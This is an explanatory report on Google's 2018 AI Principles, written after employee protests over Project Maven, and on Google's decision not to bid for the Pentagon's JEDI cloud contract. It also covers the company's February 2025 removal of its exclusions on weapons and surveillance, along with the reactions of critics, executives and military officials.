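# Google's 2018 withdrawal from the JEDI cloud contract and the 2025 revision of its AI Principles

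## What did Google promise in June 2018, and why?

Google's AI Principles are its public statement of how it will develop and sell artificial intelligence. Chief executive Sundar Pichai published the first version on 7 June 2018, after thousands of employees had protested against Google's work on Project Maven, a programme of the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon). It contained seven objectives and a list of four kinds of application that Google would not pursue, including weapons. In October 2018 Google declined to bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, citing the new principles as one reason. Google removed the list of excluded applications from the principles in February 2025.

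### Project Maven

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were filming far more than its analysts could watch. In the founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), the deputy secretary of defense told a new team to start with drone video from the campaign against Islamic State. Software would detect objects in the footage, classify them and alert an analyst. That summer Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel in charge, said the team would begin with 38 classes of object and that he hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. The Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* also quotes him as saying that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

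The Center for Public Integrity's *The Pentagon Tries to Win Hearts and Minds in Silicon Valley* cites sources familiar with Maven who described software that tagged objects and helped analysts narrow their focus on potential targets, but did not choose the targets or order strikes. *Google will not renew Pentagon contract for AI* (2018), a New York Times story run by The Bend Bulletin, notes that some drones rely on this kind of analysis to identify people for missile strikes. These accounts can both be true, because Maven's software was one step removed from the weapon. Whether a ban on weapons covers such software depends on the ban's wording.

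Google joined Maven in September 2017 on an 18-month contract, which it did not publicise. It worked through another contractor, ECS Federal, under terms that barred press releases unless both sides agreed. In emails reported in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), Aileen Black of Google's defence sales team put the company's share at $15 million and expected the programme's budget to grow to $250 million a year. (Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, later told staff that the contract was "only" for $9 million.) Black also linked Maven to the Pentagon's wider move to the cloud, and described the Pentagon's faster security certification of Google's cloud as "priceless". Fei-Fei Li, then head scientist at Google Cloud, worried about how the deal would look and called it "red meat to the media".

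Most employees knew nothing of this until early 2018, when word spread on an internal mailing list. About a week later, on 6 March, Conger and Cameron made it public on the technology site Gizmodo in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. They reported that some staff were outraged that Google was lending its resources to drone surveillance, while others thought the project raised ethical questions that needed an answer. A Google spokesperson said that the company was supplying interfaces to TensorFlow, its open-source machine learning software, for use on unclassified data. The spokesperson said that the software flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only".

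### The employee letter

That answer did not satisfy the employees who wrote to Pichai that "Google should not be in the business of war". They demanded that Google cancel Maven immediately, and that it publish and enforce a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018) reproduces both demands. The signers argued that the work would damage Google's brand and its ability to hire, and that the company could not hand moral responsibility for its technology to third parties.

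Reports of the number of signatures differ mostly because the letter was still circulating. The New York Times' *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, from April, gives more than 3,100. By the start of June, the usual figure was about 4,000 or slightly more. Around a dozen employees resigned. More than 700 academics signed a separate letter asking Google to end the contract and commit to never developing military technologies (The Intercept, 2018).

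On 1 June 2018 Greene told her staff that the contract would run out in March 2019 and that "there will be no follow-on to Maven", as reported in Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). This was less than the signers had asked for, because Google would keep working on Maven for another nine months and, according to The Intercept's sources, had not committed to turning down other military AI contracts. Greene's division was still pursuing JEDI. Six days later Google issued a narrower version of the policy that the employees wanted.

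### The principles

Google published the principles as a blog post under Pichai's name. They set out seven broad objectives: AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be made available for uses consistent with these aims. Google said it would "assess" its projects against the objectives, which leaves much to judgement.

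The exclusion list, under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue", looks firmer. Pichai wrote that Google would not "design or deploy" AI in four areas:

1. "Technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm." If a project carried a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead "only where we believe that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks", and would add "appropriate safety constraints".
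2. "Weapons or other technologies", if their "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people".
3. Any "technologies that gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms".
4. Any "technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

Each of these has an important qualifier. The exclusion of harmful technology depends on weighing harms against benefits, and Google makes that judgment itself, since the test is what "we believe". The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 objected in *Google* that the company had not defined harm or explained how it would strike the balance when something harmed one group and benefited another. *Google’s new principles on AI need to be better*, by academics writing in The Conversation, rejected the weighing altogether. Responding to similar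 language in the first objective, it argued that a company may not sacrifice some people's human rights to benefit others.

The weapons clause depends on a technology's "principal purpose or implementation". It clearly rules out a missile guidance system. An image classifier with many civilian uses is harder to judge, because injury is not its principal purpose even if a drone crew relies on it. The words "or implementation" could still bring it under the clause, since they concern what the customer does with the tool, but "directly" narrows the clause again. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, thought it unclear which weapons the clause covered. Bloomberg's *Google Renounces AI Weapons; Will Still Work With Military* reported a different concern from Miles Brundage, then an AI policy researcher at Oxford, that a clause about injury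 to people could leave Google free to help with cyberattacks or with autonomous weapons aimed at buildings.

Google told Bloomberg that it would not have bid for Maven had the principles existed. So in June 2018 the company read its principles fairly strictly, as ruling out a tool that flagged objects for a human analyst. But neither Pichai's post nor the one Google Cloud published the same day explains which clause would have ruled Maven out. In its post, Google Cloud also said more broadly that Google would "not support the use of AI for weaponized systems", with no mention of principal purpose.

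Google excluded only surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms", and there may not be many such norms. Peter Asaro, who had organised the academics' letter, told Bloomberg that states dispute the norms on espionage, mass surveillance and even drone surveillance. In *How Good Are Google's New AI Ethics Principles* (2018), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked Google to say that it meant the Necessary and Proportionate Principles, a set of human rights standards for surveillance, and "not merely the prevailing practice" of countries that spy on nearly everyone else's citizens. The surveillance exclusion seems the weakest of the four, because it forbids very little if the accepted norm is whatever most governments do.

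The last exclusion has a similar difficulty, because EFF considered it far from settled how international law applies to AI, especially in military settings. The exclusion also depends on a technology's "purpose", but the academics in The Conversation pointed out that human rights standards for business cover effects too.

Most of what Google sells is neither a weapon nor obviously harmless, and for technology with several uses Pichai offered four factors to consider in place of a ban. They appear under the seventh objective, outside the exclusion list:

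- the technology's primary purpose and likely use, including how easily someone could adapt it to a harmful one
- whether it is unique or generally available
- whether its use will have a significant impact
- what Google itself is doing: supplying general-purpose tools, integrating tools for a customer, or building something custom.

Pichai did not rank these factors or set a threshold for any of them, and they conflict when applied to Maven. TensorFlow is open source and generally available, but an internal timeline obtained by The Intercept describes Google engineers continually working with the military to improve the product, including its user interface, which looks much more like custom work. The promise attached to the factors was also mild, committing Google only to "work to limit potentially harmful or abusive applications". According to Kelleher, CNBC observed that earlier Google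 guidelines had been more explicit, and that Google reportedly attributed the change to its inability to control every use of its technology.

After listing the exclusions, Pichai wrote that Google was not developing AI for use in weapons but would continue "our work with governments and the military in many other areas", a commitment the employees had not asked for. He named cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and said the company would "actively look for more ways" to help. In the cloud post, Google added productivity tools and "other forms of cloud initiatives" to the list. It also refused to cancel the Maven contract early, saying that Google Cloud "honors its contracts".

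The principles gave the employees part of what they wanted. Their letter had asked Google never to build "warfare technology", a term broad enough to cover logistics software or a military data centre. Google promised not to build weapons, but it would continue selling to the armed forces.

### "Concrete standards"

Pichai insisted that the principles were "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development", not just theory, and that they would affect business decisions. For the reasons above, critics doubted that the standards were concrete. They were just as doubtful that the principles would govern Google's work.

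CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*, an Associated Press report, noted that Pichai had not specified how Google would be accountable for keeping to the principles, beyond making them public. Kate Crawford, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, asked who would decide and how. She wrote in a tweet, quoted by AI Business (2018), that principles with no process, internal appeal or independent review amounted to "no real accountability". But a person familiar with the company told Bloomberg that Google would build the principles into its existing product reviews and set up an internal review board that year. EFF objected to an internal process because the public would have to trust reviews it could not see.

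The complaint about enforcement seems more serious than the one about vagueness. Courts often apply vague words, and their rulings make those words less vague over time. Google, however, would interpret its own words in private, with its own revenue at stake.

The principles drew some praise as well as hostility. EFF called them "a good first step" and recommended that other technology companies consider something similar. Bloomberg noted that Microsoft's chief executive had proposed comparable principles in 2016, but without mentioning the military. Employees described the mood inside Google as lukewarm. One who had signed the petition was glad that the company had finally addressed the issue but thought the language on surveillance was too cautious.

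Google also left itself room to change its mind. In the 2018 post, Pichai wrote of the company's general "willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". A later PDF, Google's *AI Principles*, lists the same four exclusions but adds: "As our experience in this space deepens, this list may evolve." That sentence does not appear in the copy of the original post stored in April 2024. The PDF also omits the post's passage on continuing military work. So at some point after June 2018, Google began to present the exclusions themselves as provisional.

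### JEDI

The first large contract to come up after Google published the principles was the one Black had in mind in 2017. JEDI, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, was a plan for the whole Pentagon to use a single commercial cloud. It would rent computing power, storage and software platforms from a company instead of running its own. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Defense’s JEDI Cloud Program*, the cloud would have to handle unclassified, secret and top secret work.

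The Pentagon planned to choose one supplier, and critics had questioned that plan before bidding opened. The contract was worth up to $10 billion over a maximum of ten years, but the winner could count on only $1 million and an initial two years, after which the Pentagon could extend the contract. The Pentagon invited bids on 26 July 2018, seven weeks after Pichai's post, and closed the competition on 9 October. The Congressional Research Service later reported that four companies submitted qualified proposals: IBM, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

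The Pentagon awarded the contract to Microsoft on 25 October 2019 (Harney, 2019, *Microsoft Wins $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract, Beating Amazon*). In July 2021 it cancelled JEDI, saying it no longer met its needs, and announced that the Joint Warfighter Cloud Capability (JWCC), with several suppliers, would replace it (Department of Defense, *Future of the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure Cloud Contract*).

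## Why did Google not bid for JEDI, and how was that judged in 2018?

Google announced on Monday 8 October 2018 that it would not bid for JEDI. The Pentagon had already extended the deadline to that Friday, 12 October. A Google spokesperson gave two reasons, according to *Google drops out of Pentagon’s US$10 billion cloud competition*, a Bloomberg story in the South China Morning Post. Google "couldn’t be assured" that the work would align with its AI Principles, and portions of the contract were "out of scope with our current government certifications". The spokesperson also criticised the Pentagon's plan to choose a single supplier, saying Google "would have submitted a compelling solution for portions of it" if the contract had been open to several.

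### Do the reasons fit together?

Google had ethical doubts about a military cloud but was willing to build part of one, probably because a sole supplier cannot choose its work, whereas one of several suppliers can leave an objectionable job to a competitor. This is an inference, since Google did not spell it out in its statement, but the design of the contract supports it. The Pentagon planned to place orders as needs arose, over as long as ten years. GAO's *Oracle America, Inc* (2018), a ruling by the Government Accountability Office on a complaint from Oracle, shows that the Pentagon had not identified every task in advance and did not have to. The Pentagon would also control the applications it ran on the supplier's machines, as the federal judge Bruggink (2019) explained in *Oracle America, Inc. v. The United States*, so Google would have been promising to host work it had not seen.

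Some of that work was likely to be close to combat. Dana Deasy, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said the system "will revolutionize how we fight and win wars", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Google bows out of Pentagon’s $10 billion cloud-computing race*, a Washington Post story. The Pentagon wanted JEDI to host 80 per cent of its existing applications. Gizmodo's *Google Drops Bid for Massive Military Cloud Computing Contract Amid Employee Pressure* quoted an earlier argument from the news site Defense One that the supplier would help the military hit targets much faster, even if the cloud had no formal part in choosing them.

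Even so, it is hard to find an item on the exclusion list that JEDI would clearly have violated. Injury is not the principal purpose of a general-purpose cloud, and Google had left government cloud work open when it published the principles. Greene had also written that Google "cannot control all downstream uses of our technology". In June the company treated that lack of control as part of the business, but in October it gave it as a reason not to bid. Refusing any contract that Google cannot be sure about is stricter than the policy Pichai published. In its October statement, Google did not name the clause it had in mind or the kind of work that worried it.

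Google's objection to a single supplier also predated the principles. In November 2017, when the Pentagon asked the industry for advice, Google replied that the Pentagon must not become "beholden to monolithic solutions or single cloud providers". Microsoft, IBM and Oracle said much the same, while Amazon, the favourite, saw advantages in a single award. Splitting the contract suited every company that expected to lose to Amazon, so ethics cannot have been Google's only reason for wanting it split.

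The Pentagon's contracting officer argued for a single supplier because people would have to configure the links between different clouds by hand, and their mistakes would give attackers new ways in. The deputy director of the Pentagon's digital service told GAO that the department lacked the technical experts to bring in several suppliers at once. GAO accepted the case for a single award in November 2018, and the DoD Office of Inspector General accepted it in its *Report on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) Cloud Procurement* (2020).

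Aileen Black, who led Google's sales to the US government, came closest to linking the ethical and commercial arguments. She told Federal News Network (2018) that Google could not be assured that the contract would fit its principles, and immediately added, "There is one single cloud vendor." The interviewer also reported that she said a single-cloud approach might itself violate the principles. This is the best support from 2018 for reading Google's statement as a worry that it would be unable to turn work down.

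Black also said the decision was not related to Project Maven. This is believable only in a narrow sense. Google may not have discussed the drone contract when it decided about JEDI, but it wrote the principles because of the protests over that contract, and it gave the principles as its first reason for not bidding. Black was more open about the business side. She said staying out made sense given Google's market position and how it sold its services, as well as its principles. She also said, in remarks quoted by Edwards (2018), that Google was "heavily pursuing" government contracts that allowed several clouds.

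### Could Google have won?

The Pentagon gives cloud services an impact level based on how sensitive the data they are allowed to hold is, and level 6 covers secret data. In October 2018 only Amazon seems to have reached level 6, and Microsoft had level 5. Google was well behind both. In March 2018 it had gained a "Moderate" authorisation under FedRAMP, the government-wide security scheme for cloud services, when its two rivals already held "High". Google announced level 4 for some key services only in November 2021 (Daniels, *Google Cloud achieves new public sector authorizations*, 2021), and it reached level 5 in December 2022 (Washington Technology, *Google Cloud gets DOD's blessing. But will it win contracts?*, 2022).

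A company did not need level 6 to bid, however. The Pentagon first tested each bid against seven pass-or-fail "gates". The security gate required three existing data centres in the United States, at least 150 miles apart, running services with FedRAMP Moderate authorisation. The winner would face tougher requirements later, and would have 30 days after the award to meet those for unclassified data. Google already held FedRAMP Moderate authorisation. Oracle admitted that it did not, and bid anyway. Another gate required the Pentagon's unclassified use to stay below half of the supplier's total, which favoured companies with a large commercial cloud. CRN's *Google Withdraws From JEDI Bidding, Criticizes Military Decision For Single Cloud Vendor* ranked Google third among public cloud providers, so size was probably not an obstacle.

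Procurement insiders told CRN that only Amazon met all of the requirements, and they took this as a sign that the Pentagon had written the contract for one company. The inspector general later found the gate requirements reasonable. Microsoft's win in 2019 also counts against the insiders' view, because Microsoft had entered the competition without level 6 authorization.

Alfred Rivera, a former senior official at the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's computing, told Federal News Network that Google's withdrawal did not surprise him. He said Google had been reluctant to build separate infrastructure for a customer and was not keen to let the Pentagon review its code or help manage its systems. He also doubted that Google could move the Pentagon's old software onto its own cloud. An anonymous industry observer said that, with Google out, the contest would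 come down to Amazon and Microsoft.

All this makes a Google victory unlikely, but IBM and Oracle also had poor odds, and both bid. Unlike them, Google would have faced another fight with its own staff over a contract it would probably lose. The poor odds and the likely staff revolt each made the other a stronger reason not to bid, and the public evidence does not show which mattered more to Google's executives.

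### The air gap

Google's technical weakness was partly a result of protest. Early in 2018, before most employees had heard of Maven, managers in the cloud division asked a group of engineers to work on an air gap, a feature that physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's. Nine of them refused because they did not think Google should help the government wage war. *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (Bloomberg News, 21 June 2018) reported this from interviews with four current and former employees. One source said Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, responded by postponing the feature. Another said the engineers had succeeded in reducing its scope.

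Security experts disagreed about how much protection an air gap gives. Jim Reavis of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, thought the comfort was largely "psychological". Government customers still wanted one, and Bloomberg News warned nearly four months before the withdrawal that Google might struggle to win portions of JEDI without it. Google used similar wording about certifications in October.

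The refusal explains only part of the gap. Unlike Amazon and Microsoft, Google had not set up a separate government cloud. The air gap was also "not technically very difficult", so Google could have given the job to other engineers. Its apparent hesitation to do so suggests that executives already feared a wider revolt, which soon followed. The employees who spoke to Bloomberg News described the "Group of Nine" as a catalyst for the larger protests against Maven. Google eventually built an isolated platform, and Google Cloud now offers its Gemini models on it at level 6 and for top secret work.

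### Kurian's account in 2021

Google gave a different account on 11 November 2021, when Thomas Kurian, Greene's successor as head of Google Cloud, published a blog post asking for a place in JWCC, the multi-supplier replacement for JEDI. He wrote that Google had not been "in a position to bid" for JEDI because its "technologies were not ready" for the Pentagon's classification levels or for some of its other technical demands. Fierce Network's *Google presses DoD to let it bid on JEDI replacement contract* quotes both remarks. Kurian added that a single award would have included "certain projects" that were "incompatible with Google's AI Principles". Nextgov's *Google wants a place on the next big DOD cloud contract* (2021) explained that with several suppliers, Google would not have to bid for orders that went against those principles. Google's 2018 statement had left readers to infer this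 connection between its principles and the single award.

Kurian gave the same two reasons as Google's spokesperson had in 2018, but he reversed their order and stated both more strongly. The spokesperson had cited the principles first, then said that Google lacked certificates for portions of the contract. Kurian said that the technology itself was not ready and that this had been enough to keep Google out. He also said that some projects would have been incompatible with the principles, whereas Google had said in 2018 only that it could not be sure the contract would fit them.

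Each explanation suited its audience. In October 2018, four months after a staff revolt, Google's employees would welcome a decision made on principle. Kurian was writing for a customer he wanted to win back, and a company can more easily announce that it has closed a technical gap than withdraw a moral objection. He seems to have overstated the case on the bidding rules, since Google had the FedRAMP authorisation that the Pentagon asked for at that stage. But he was probably right that Google could not have done the classified work at the time, because its air gap was unfinished.

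### Employees claim the credit

The Tech Workers Coalition, which campaigns for employees to have a say in tech companies' decisions, rejected both of Google's reasons. It tweeted on 9 October that Google had "every intention of bidding" and that its executives had spent a great deal of time courting military officials. In its view, the company "only dropped out due to sustained employee pressure". CircleID's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon’s $10B Cloud Competition* (2018) includes the tweet. The coalition also told Bloomberg that tech workers "have significant power, and are increasingly willing to use it".

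Other reporting supports part of the coalition's account, although the coalition had an obvious interest in claiming a victory. According to Gizmodo, Google had pursued JEDI quietly because it feared how staff would react. Pichai had visited the Pentagon at the end of September to repair relations, according to Data Center Dynamics. Google had also known for months that it lacked the higher certifications, but had pursued the contract anyway. The coalition went too far in treating principles and pressure as rival explanations, because Google would not have had the principles without the pressure. Nolan (2026) similarly concluded in Fortune that the 2018 revolt had made Google wary of any defence work.

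On 12 October, the day bids were due, a group calling itself "Employees of Microsoft" published an open letter on Medium asking the company not to bid. Its central claim, reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *An open letter to Microsoft*, was that many of the company's staff did not want their work to be "used for waging war". The group held up Google's protesters as an example, arguing that they had understood what was wrong with such projects and had forced their company to act. It also asked how Microsoft's AI principles applied to violent uses of the technology, and how workers would know whether their work was aiding "profiling, surveillance, or killing", as Gizmodo reported.

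Microsoft submitted its bid the same day. A spokesperson said the company could not verify that the letter was authentic, but Medium confirmed to The Hill that Microsoft employees had written it (*Microsoft employees urge company not to pursue $10 billion Pentagon contract*). The letter was anonymous, so it is hard to judge how much support it had. Amazon workers issued a similar statement within days, and the Tech Workers Coalition's *Issue 22* (2018) printed an extract. The workers said they were following Google's and Microsoft's employees, and that no one should profit from "increasing the lethality" of the military.

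Microsoft gave its full answer on 26 October in *Technology and the US military* (2018), a post by its president, Brad Smith. He wrote that the people who defend the United States should have the best technology available, including Microsoft's. Employees who disagreed could ask to move to other projects. To those who feared that AI would be misused in war, Smith replied that elected civilians and the courts control the American military. He said Microsoft would not withdraw, and that a company that did would have less chance to influence the rules.

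Smith's reply addressed individual employees' objections of conscience better than it addressed their letter. Employees who moved to another team would no longer have to build the military cloud, but Microsoft would still build it, and Smith named no military use that the company would refuse. The two companies differed mainly over who should set the limits. Google had written its own list, while Microsoft was prepared to leave most of the decision to the government. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had taken a similar position on 10 October, when a student at the Naval Academy asked about Google's withdrawal. According to Defense One's *Microsoft, Amazon CEOs Vow to Continue Defense Work* (2018), Nadella said Microsoft would have its own committee to guide its choices, but that in democracies it would "rely on our democratic process" and on the ethics of the institutions it worked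 with.

### Bezos and the Pentagon

Jeff Bezos, then chief executive of Amazon, said more bluntly at a WIRED conference on 15 October that if big technology companies turned their backs on the Pentagon, "this country is going to be in trouble". He added that part of a leader's job was to make the right decision even when it was unpopular. Amazon had bid for JEDI three days earlier and was the company most likely to win. At a briefing that he said Microsoft and Oracle had paid for, William Schneider, a former Reagan administration official, complained that Google's offices had places to recharge a Fitbit but no American flags.

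Bob Work, the former deputy secretary of defense who had set up Maven, made a more careful criticism. In an interview reported in *Google announces withdrawal from DoD's JEDI cloud contract* (Wagner, 2018), he called relations between Google and the Pentagon "quite fraught". He accepted that Google had the right to choose whom it worked with, but thought a company willing to help should state its concerns and ask how the military would use the technology. That advice is sensible for a project with a defined task, like Maven, but it would have helped less with JEDI, because the Pentagon itself did not know what it would be running on the cloud in ten years.

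At a security conference in Halifax, Canada, on 17 November, General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and America's most senior officer, said he had "a hard time" with companies that worked hard to enter the Chinese market but would not work with the American military. "We are the good guys," he said. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon Frustrated By Silicon Valley Rejection* (2018) connected the remark with Google's decisions on Maven and JEDI, its AI centre in Beijing and its work on a censored search engine for China. On 6 December Dunford called the companies' position "inexplicable", according to Reuters' *Top U.S. general urges Google to work with military* (2018). By March 2019 he was saying that American companies' work in China brought "a direct benefit to the Chinese military", as quoted in Task & Purpose.

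Journalists drew the contrast with China before Dunford did. On 16 October, The Next Web's *Amazon gets patriotic while Google embraces censorship* (2018) compared Bezos's remarks with Google's position on Chinese censorship at the same conference. Data Center Dynamics's report on the withdrawal pointed out that the search engine, known as Project Dragonfly, would probably break several of Google's own principles, including those on surveillance and human rights.

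Data Center Dynamics's objection is better than Dunford's, which depends on the claim that any work with Chinese industry ends up helping the Chinese army. That claim is more plausible for AI research than for a search engine. Data Center Dynamics relied only on what Google itself had said. If Google would turn down a Pentagon contract because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, it should not have been developing a product that seemed likely to violate them. This is a reason to drop Dragonfly, but it does not show that Google should have bid for JEDI.

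Google said its critics had read too much into its decisions. Kent Walker, one of its most senior executives, later described the choice to leave Maven as "discrete" and said it did not reflect a "broader principle or an unwillingness" to work with the Pentagon. Roll Call reported that he listed work Google was already doing with the Pentagon, including cybersecurity, healthcare and tools to identify deepfake videos.

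## What did Google remove in February 2025, and how was that judged?

Google removed the exclusion list from its AI Principles on Tuesday 4 February 2025. It announced the new version in a blog post, *Responsible AI*, by James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Much of the post was about an annual progress report and a safety framework for advanced models. Under the heading "Updating AI Principles", they wrote that the principles would now focus on "three core tenets", but they did not mention that the list had been removed. The Washington Post's *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) reported that the list was still on Google's website on 30 January. The Daily Beast's *Google Quietly Lifts Ban on AI Use for Surveillance and Weapons* reported that Google also added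 a note to Pichai's 2018 post directing readers to the new text.

Journalists noticed the timing. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) pointed out that Pichai had attended President Trump's inauguration weeks earlier. BBC's *Concern over Google ending ban on AI weapons* noted that the post appeared just before annual results in which Google's parent company, Alphabet, said it would spend $75 billion on AI projects that year. Neither coincidence proves much, but Google's *AI and security* (2025) is a better clue. In that set of articles, dated 29 January, Google urged industry and government to work together on national security, six days before it changed the principles.

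### The two texts

The three tenets are "bold innovation", "responsible development and deployment" and "collaborative progress, together". Google listed several commitments under each one, many of them shorter versions of the 2018 objectives.

| Subject | 2018 principles | 2025 principles |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits and risks | Proceed where likely benefits "substantially exceed" foreseeable risks | Proceed where likely benefits "substantially outweigh" foreseeable risks |
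| Harmful technology | Refuse, unless benefits substantially outweigh risks; add safety constraints | Use safeguards to "mitigate unintended or harmful outcomes" |
| Weapons | Refuse if the principal purpose or implementation is injury | No mention |
| Surveillance | Refuse if it violates internationally accepted norms | No mention, but a general commitment to privacy |
| International law and human rights | Refuse if the technology's purpose contravenes them | Use oversight, due diligence and feedback to "align with" them |
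| Human control | "Appropriate human direction and control" | "Appropriate human oversight" |
| People affected | Opportunities for feedback, explanations and appeal | Feedback mechanisms |

Google kept the weighing of benefits against risks almost word for word. It had appeared twice in the 2018 principles, in the first objective and in the exclusion of harmful technology, so removing that exclusion changed little.

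Removing the weapons and surveillance clauses changed more, because Google did not replace them. The new principles also do not mention national security or democracy, which appear only in the accompanying post, so the principles do not limit Google to democratic customers.

In 2018, Google's principles treated international law and human rights as grounds for refusing a project. The 2025 version instead says that Google's oversight should "align" with them, and with "user goals" and "social responsibility". Google did not say which of the three should prevail when they conflict, as they easily could if the user is an army or a police force. *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) called the new wording "an almost meaningless reference to human rights" and the old commitment "clear and bold".

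The old clause covered only a technology's purpose. Due diligence can also examine effects, so a careful reviewer might now catch harms that the 2018 wording missed. But the new clause commits Google only to having a process, not to stopping when the process finds a problem. Manyika and Hassabis were firmer in their post, writing that Google's work would "stay consistent with" international law and human rights. A reviewer who wanted to refuse a project on these grounds would do better to cite the post than the principles. The principles still used the "align with" wording on 24 September 2026, when ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' policies, captured the page.

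The post also kept part of the 2018 guidance on technology with several uses. Google would "take into account" whether a job needed custom research or relied on general-purpose, widely available technology. Manyika and Hassabis left out two of the other 2018 factors, which were how easily someone could adapt a technology to a harmful use and how large its impact would be.

Finally, they pointed to Google's product policies and terms of use, which contain "prohibitions like illegal use of our services". Such prohibitions are a poor substitute for the weapons clause, because the law permits a great deal of killing in war and many governments have legalised their own surveillance.

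### What a reviewer could refuse

Suppose a Google sales team wants to build guidance software for a democratic ally's missiles. A reviewer could have refused immediately under the 2018 principles, because the software's principal purpose is to injure people. Under the 2025 principles, the reviewer has to argue that the risks are too great. The sales team can answer that accurate missiles kill fewer bystanders and that the ally has a right to defend itself, which may be good arguments but would have been irrelevant in 2018.

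A system for tracking an ethnic minority by facial recognition would probably fail review under either version of the principles. A reviewer in 2018 could cite the surveillance and human rights exclusions, while a reviewer in 2025 would have to rely on the severity of the harm and the promise in the post, and would need managers to agree.

Google interpreted its 2018 principles as ruling out software like Maven's, but the 2025 principles do not obviously rule it out. The revision makes the least difference for a general-purpose cloud like JEDI, because the 2018 exclusion list had not clearly ruled that out.

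Some accounts exaggerated what Google had removed. Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) described the deleted section as one that "prohibited military use", but Pichai had promised that Google would keep working with the military. Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) described a former ban on AI whose primary purpose was surveillance, but Google had ruled out only surveillance that broke accepted norms.

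### Google's case

Manyika and Hassabis began by saying that AI had gone from "a niche research topic in the lab" to something nearly as common as mobile phones, with countless organisations building on it. Their unstated conclusion is presumably that a company cannot keep a sensible list of forbidden uses for a technology that people use for everything. This is a fair point about policing customers, but it is less persuasive about weapons, because Google had dealt with general-purpose tools separately in 2018.

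They also argued that common standards had developed since 2018. The G7, the International Organization for Standardization and several democracies had published frameworks for safe AI, and Google now based its progress report on one from NIST, the American standards agency. Good shared rules reduce a company's need for its own, but the existing ones do not cover what Google deleted. NYU Stern noted that the European Union's AI Act excludes military applications. *Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work*, a supportive editorial in The Batch, a newsletter from Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, conceded that no widely accepted global framework governs AI in combat.

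Their last argument was that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that "democracies should lead". Companies and governments that valued freedom, equality and human rights should therefore, they wrote, work together on AI that "supports national security". This is a serious reason for Google to do more for the armed forces of democracies, but it does not explain why Google had to remove the whole list. Google could have narrowed the weapons clause and kept its promise not to build technology whose purpose violates human rights, one of the values they cited.

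Hassabis defended the change in person the following week, telling Axios, "Our values and our intent has not changed." He said the differences were that many companies now offered capable models and that Western democratic values were "under threat". He wanted Google to help defend against cyberattacks and biological attacks that use AI. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, though he noted that some countries were building them. He was confident that Google had the right committees and senior people to weigh the trade-offs.

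In April, Hassabis went further in an interview with Time. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, reminded him that when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it had agreed not to use the laboratory's technology for military purposes, and asked whether he had compromised to pursue human-level AI. Hassabis said he did not think so and added, "Nothing's changed about our principles." He said the fundamental test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and that respect for international law and human rights was "all still in there".

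He also explained the distinction between general and bespoke work better than the post had. Anyone can use an open-source model for anything, so he regarded technology at that level as a commodity. He said Google would save its bespoke work for fields where it was the best in the world, such as cyber defence and biosecurity, and where he thought it had a moral duty to help.

This explanation has two weaknesses. Hassabis acknowledged that open models were "maybe not quite as good" as the best proprietary ones, and an army that pays Google presumably wants the better model. His examples also did not require the change. Pichai had put cybersecurity on the list of permitted military work in 2018, and defending people against biological attack was never a weapons project. Hassabis's claim that nothing had changed is true of the weighing test but not of the exclusions. Turner's 2026 essay, *Why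 I Left Google DeepMind*, describes him as still insisting that the principles "haven't changed". Hassabis personally opposes autonomous weapons, but Google did not write that view into the principles.

Kent Walker was franker with employees that February, telling them that strict prohibitions no longer suited the company's situation. This is hard to reconcile with Hassabis's account. If the prohibitions no longer suited Google, they must have ruled out something it wanted to do, or at least wanted to be free to consider.

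### What the critics feared

Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team, predicted that Google would "probably now work on deploying technology directly that can kill people" (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). She also said the deletion erased the work of many people who had pushed for the rules from inside the company. The new principles permit what she predicted if Google judges the benefits large enough. Whether Google would take such work depends on its managers and customers.

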